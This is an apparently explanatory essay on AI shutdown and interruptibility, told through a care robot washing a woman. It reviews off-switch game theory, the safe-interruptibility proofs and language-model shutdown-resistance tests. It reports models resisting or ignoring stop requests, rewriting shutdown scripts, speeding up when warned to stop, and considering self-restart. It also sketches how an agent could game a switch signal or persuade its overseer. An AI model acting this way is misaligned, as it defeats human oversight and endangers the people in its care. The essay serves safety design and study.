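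With a held switch, her wet hand slips one time in ten and the arm stops needlessly. Deferring then yields 0.9 × 3.8 = 3.42, which is less than 3.5, so the agent has a reason to get round the switch even though its only goal is to benefit her. With these numbers, it has that reason whenever her hand slips more than about 8 per cent of the time.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare a stop of this kind to lightning, because it gives the robot no information about whether its action was good. Nuisance stops already tempt people to tape down a switch, and they could tempt a well-meaning agent to get round the control too. The comparison doesn't show that the stop button is safer overall, because it leaves out the harm of washing a woman who has fainted, which a well-designed agent would also have to count.

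### Later versions of the game

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) recast the problem as a formal game of incomplete information, in which chance first sets the action's value and only the human sees it. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) objected that this version modelled irrational people as picking the worse option on purpose. People more often choose badly because they are hurried or the options seem alike.

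In Benavoli and colleagues' version, the human tells the robot which of several options she prefers, such as different amounts of butter in a risotto, and she makes more mistakes when two options are nearly equal. The robot learns her tastes from these answers and then decides whether to defer. They found that the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain about her tastes. Uncertainty alone doesn't guarantee good behaviour, though.

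All of these games assume that the robot is trying to do what is good for the human. An agent whose only goal is to finish the wash can already tell that stopping would hinder that goal, so the human's decision has no value to it. The original game also covers a single decision in which the human is the only source of information, whereas a washing robot may also have a camera. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, gather more information, and then decide.

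### How interruptions bias learning

Many robots learn by *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries actions and repeats those that earn reward. Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), asked how to interrupt such a robot repeatedly without teaching it to avoid interruptions. Their example is a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. Half the time it rains, and someone has to shut the robot down and bring it in, so it earns nothing. Working outside therefore earns 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors, although its owner wanted the outside boxes brought in first.

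The robot has treated the shutdowns as part of the job, as though the yard itself were unrewarding. Orseau and Armstrong instead describe an interruption as a temporary, forced change to the robot's own behaviour. They call an agent *safely interruptible* if it eventually learns to act as though nobody will ever interrupt it again.

Whether an agent has this property depends on how it learns. Two standard methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, both keep a running estimate, Q, of how much reward each action leads to. After each action, they move the estimate towards a target:

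**Q-learning: r + γ · (value of the best next action)**

**Sarsa: r + γ · (value of the next action actually taken)**

Here r is the reward just received, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose the arm has reached the woman's neck, where washing is worth 1 and standing still is worth 0. Half the time she lets go, which forces the arm to stand still. If we leave out γ, Q-learning values reaching the neck at 1, because washing is the best action there, even if she forced the arm to stop. Sarsa values it at 0.5 on average, because it counts the forced stops. If washing her shoulders again is worth 0.6, Sarsa will learn to avoid her neck, while Q-learning will still learn to move there.

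Orseau and Armstrong proved that, with a small change, Sarsa also ends up unaffected by interruptions. When someone interrupts the robot, the modified program updates its estimate with an action the robot would have chosen itself instead of the one forced on it.

Both proofs concern what happens in the long run, and both require the robot to keep trying every action in every situation. Constant interruptions could prevent that, so some presses must have no effect while the robot is learning. Under one schedule proved to be sufficient, the robot could ignore one press in ten after 100 visits to a situation and one in a hundred after 10,000. That is acceptable in a simulation, but a robot that is washing somebody must respond to every press.

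The results still count against the idea that any sufficiently capable agent must resist interruption. Orseau and Armstrong proved that a version of the property holds even for an idealised agent, too demanding for any real computer to run, that can learn to behave well in any predictable world a computer could simulate. They left open whether it holds for methods that adjust an agent's behaviour directly instead of estimating the value of each action. Much of the reinforcement learning used to train today's language models works this way.

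### When a training episode ends as the hand opens

Robots usually practise in *episodes*, each running from a starting point to an end. The obvious way to train with a held switch is to end the episode when the person lets go, but this brings back the warehouse problem even for Q-learning. Suppose the arm earns one point for each minute of a ten-minute wash and the woman lets go after four. The program treats her letting go as part of the task and records that no more points followed, so whatever the arm did in the fourth minute appears to have lost it six points.

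The arm will then learn to avoid whatever tends to come before a release. Sometimes this is useful, for instance if it stops scrubbing a sore spot. But people also let go after a warning that the arm is about to move, or when they can see clearly what it is doing, so the arm may learn to give fewer warnings and to work where she can't see it.

A better program would mark the release as an outside interruption and estimate the missing six points as though the wash had continued. Discarding the interrupted washes instead would leave the arm learning only from people who held on to the end, and Orseau and Armstrong warn that removing interrupted histories probably introduces a bias of its own.

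This advice seems to conflict with the off-switch game, where the robot should treat a stop as evidence that its action was bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues regard the two approaches as complementary, since theirs is about what the robot should decide and the other is about how it learns. A care robot could follow both if it learned what the woman likes by asking her after the wash, and left the switch out of its training. It could still learn to seek good ratings for their own sake, but that would not make her switch less effective.

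### Tests on language models

So far the argument has concerned what an agent might gain. Since 2025, several groups have tested whether language models act on it.

*Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* describes a 2026 test by Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour. A language model steered a robot dog on patrol around a room with a red shutdown button. After seeing a person press the button, the model acted to prevent the shutdown in 3 of 10 trials with the real robot and 52 of 100 in simulation. Telling the model to allow the shutdown made resistance less common, but it still occurred in simulation.

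Three in ten trials is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 7 and 65 per cent, so the physical robot may have behaved no differently from the simulated one. More importantly, the button worked through software that the model could alter. A button wired to the motors' power supply wouldn't have given it that opportunity.

In the larger software study, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) tested thirteen models in more than 100,000 trials. Some models interfered with a shutdown mechanism up to 97 per cent of the time despite an explicit instruction not to. Thorstad replies that most of the interference came from one model, xAI's Grok 4. Even Grok 4 resisted in only 2 per cent of trials once the instruction gave shutdown priority over everything else.

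### Was the instruction unclear?

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* offers a simpler explanation for the results of an earlier Palisade test, which involved maths problems and no robot. The models were told to finish the problems and also to allow a shutdown that would prevent them from finishing, but nobody had told them clearly which instruction mattered more.

Google DeepMind's researchers repeated the test with their company's Gemini 2.5 Pro. When they told the model only that it might have to shut down and should comply, it complied at once in 84 per cent of trials. When they said that shutting down took priority over the problems, it complied in all 1,000 trials. It still complied every time when they added that a newer model would replace it. When given the clearer instructions, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini each complied in all 500 trials. All three models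 also shut down if the request came after they had finished the task.

The researchers concluded that the original test gave little evidence of a survival drive. They didn't claim that their wording would work everywhere, and Palisade's own clarified instructions had been less successful. A perfect score in 1,000 trials is also consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3 per cent. At that rate, a care robot that people stop ten times a day would resist about 11 stops a year.

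One commenter on the post thought the models avoided shutdown because they had worked out that doing so would help them finish, not because of ambiguity. In this view, a firm instruction merely outweighed that reasoning. The same reasoning could lead to other unwanted behaviour that no instruction mentions, so developers would have to forbid each case separately. Someone replied that the test showed only that models avoid shutdown because they are in the middle of a particular task, not that they have learned to preserve themselves in general.

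If a robot arm keeps moving against a woman's back after she tries to stop it, it can hurt her as much when it misjudges that she would want her hair rinsed first as when it acts to preserve itself. The reason matters more to the developer, because better instructions can fix a misunderstanding but may only hide a general tendency to resist being stopped.

### Results from newer models

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven more recent models in October 2026 by inserting stop requests into recorded software tasks. The models could check a digital signature to see whether a request came from the person in charge. Across 63,000 tests, they failed to comply in 0.8 to 3.6 per cent of cases, depending on the set of tasks.

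The table gives results for the tasks that caused the most trouble. The last column covers 32 trials per model in which the researchers planted a fake stop request in data the agent was reading, so obeying it was a mistake.

| Model | Didn't comply, signature check available | Didn't comply, no signature check | Obeyed a fake request |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
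| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

When the models had no way to check who was asking them to stop, they faced the same problem as the agent in Perez's account that obeyed a stranger. Gemini 3.1 Pro usually stopped for anyone, including impostors. Fable 5 almost never stopped for an impostor, but it also kept going after nearly a quarter of genuine requests.

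A signature check considerably reduced failures in most models but did not eliminate them. In one set of tasks, taken from real programmers' sessions, about 61 per cent of the failures came after the model had run the check and received confirmation that the request was genuine. Some models' stated reasons were that the task came first or was nearly finished. DeepSeek V4 Pro's failure rate rose from 1.6 to 6.1 per cent towards the end of one set of tasks, and a robot with the same tendency would be hardest to stop when it had almost finished its task.

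Models seldom said that they were refusing to stop. Without the signature check, the model just kept working in 77 per cent of the failures. Some models also hurried when warned that they were running out of budget, although the warning included an instruction to stop. A robot arm that sped up when someone asked it to stop would be worse than one that ignored the request.

DeepSeek also commissioned an outside safety test of V4 Pro, and the result was much less reassuring. Faisal's *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script* (2026) reports that the model acted against its shutdown in 40 per cent of the relevant tests when it had no added safeguards. These were scripted tests, not ordinary use. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) states that DeepSeek paid for the work but didn't review or veto the findings, so there is little reason to suspect the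 company influenced the figure.

Versions of one model had rates of 6.7, 8.5 and 40 per cent, so no single number can describe how readily that model accepts being stopped. Perez adds that the scenarios are stylised, that models often treat them as possible tests, and that nobody knows how often this happens in real use. Except in the robot dog test, the program was also asked to stop itself, whereas a red button that cuts power to the motors works without the program's cooperation.

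### If the hand becomes the grader

In reinforcement learning, a grader scores the agent's behaviour, and the agent may learn to get high scores without doing what its designers wanted. Orseau and Armstrong mention a program that learned to pause a game of Tetris forever so that it wouldn't lose.

A developer might find it convenient to train an agent on the held switch, treating it as a continuous signal of whether the person is content. Suppose the arm earns one point for every second that the woman holds on. One version asks whether the water is too hot and warns her before it moves to her neck. She lets go for half a minute each time, so the arm earns 540 of a possible 600 points. Another version asks nothing, gives no warning and earns all 600. Training favours the second version, even though the first took better care of her.

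The arm would also earn 600 points if she fainted with her hand wedged beneath her, because the switch meant for stopping the robot would have become a score for it to maximise. A grader-pleasing agent could exploit this without planning to, just by learning that drowsy people let go less often and then favouring warm water, a soft voice and long washes late in the evening.

If each press of a stop button lowers the agent's score, the agent also learns to prevent presses, and the easiest way may be to keep the supervisor from noticing anything wrong. A hold-to-continue switch gives the agent more to learn from because it produces a signal continuously, whereas a supervisor might press a stop button once a month.

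### Keeping the signal away from the agent

A designer should therefore put the control on hardware that the agent can't write to. Perez observes that a model's output does nothing until a surrounding program carries it out. If a safety-rated channel connects the switch to the motors' power, the switch will stop the arm whatever the agent outputs. This channel also doesn't make the robot worse at washing, whereas Thorstad argues that the technical proposals for making agents accept shutdown greatly reduce performance.

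An agent that controls a robot arm may also be able to operate the switch without touching any software, by using the arm to press the woman's fingers closed. A three-position switch would stop the arm if it squeezed hard, but a gentle squeeze could keep the switch in its middle position. The safety controller should therefore keep the arm away from the hand that holds the switch and from any stop button on the wall. The agent should also be unable to change that controller's settings or send messages on the channel that carries the heartbeat.

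The other rule is not to train on the signal, which is difficult because a release can lower the score indirectly. Even if a developer leaves the switch out of the reward, she may still reward finished washes, and a wash is less likely to finish if the person holding the switch lets go. To avoid this, the training program has to treat every release as an outside interruption, not as a failure.

A company can also select for avoiding stops without a training algorithm, for example by testing five versions of its software and selling the one that customers stop least often. That version might be the gentlest, or it might be the best at keeping people from objecting. Engineers still need to count how often people let go of the control in order to find faults, but somebody should look at why people let go before anyone uses the count to choose a version.

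### Why neither rule stops persuasion

Hardware can guarantee that the robot arm stops when the operator lets go of the switch, but an agent that talks to her can influence whether she lets go. Leaving the switch's signal out of training removes one way for the agent to learn how to do this. However, a language model has already learned a great deal about persuasion from human writing, and it may have a reason to persuade her whenever it has a task to finish.

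*得知将被关停后，OpenAI内部模型曾考虑实现自我重启* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, reports a mild example at OpenAI. A model working as a researcher's assistant read in a chat that an update would shut down its instance. It considered arranging its own restart but dropped the idea. It saved notes for a handover, warned the researcher about the interruption and asked for a missing access key. After receiving the key, it moved itself to the new system. Marcus Williams, a safety researcher at OpenAI, didn't consider this behaviour misaligned, but said that a model which prepares for shutdown could make other incidents more serious.

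Most of this is what a good assistant would do. Orseau and Armstrong had suggested that an agent that knows about a scheduled interruption should prepare for it, to reduce the harm it does. The model got the key because someone with the authority to provide it chose to do so, and storing the key more securely wouldn't have changed that.

The woman in the shower has the same kind of authority over her switch. The arm might tell her that it's nearly finished and ask her to hold on a little longer. A designer can't simply forbid such messages, because they may be true and useful, but the arm could repeat them every time she begins to loosen her grip. Perez describes exercises in which models got past human overseers, partly through skill and partly because the overseers had grown inattentive and trusting. The woman would probably trust a polite machine too, after it had washed her safely two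 hundred times.

Designers can make persuasion harder by limiting the robot to fixed phrases while it is touching someone, or by having it go quiet when her grip loosens. They can also give a stop button to a carer who sees the arm but doesn't hear what the agent says. A force limit or a cap on the length of the wash doesn't depend on anyone's judgement, so it still applies even if the agent persuades her to keep holding on.
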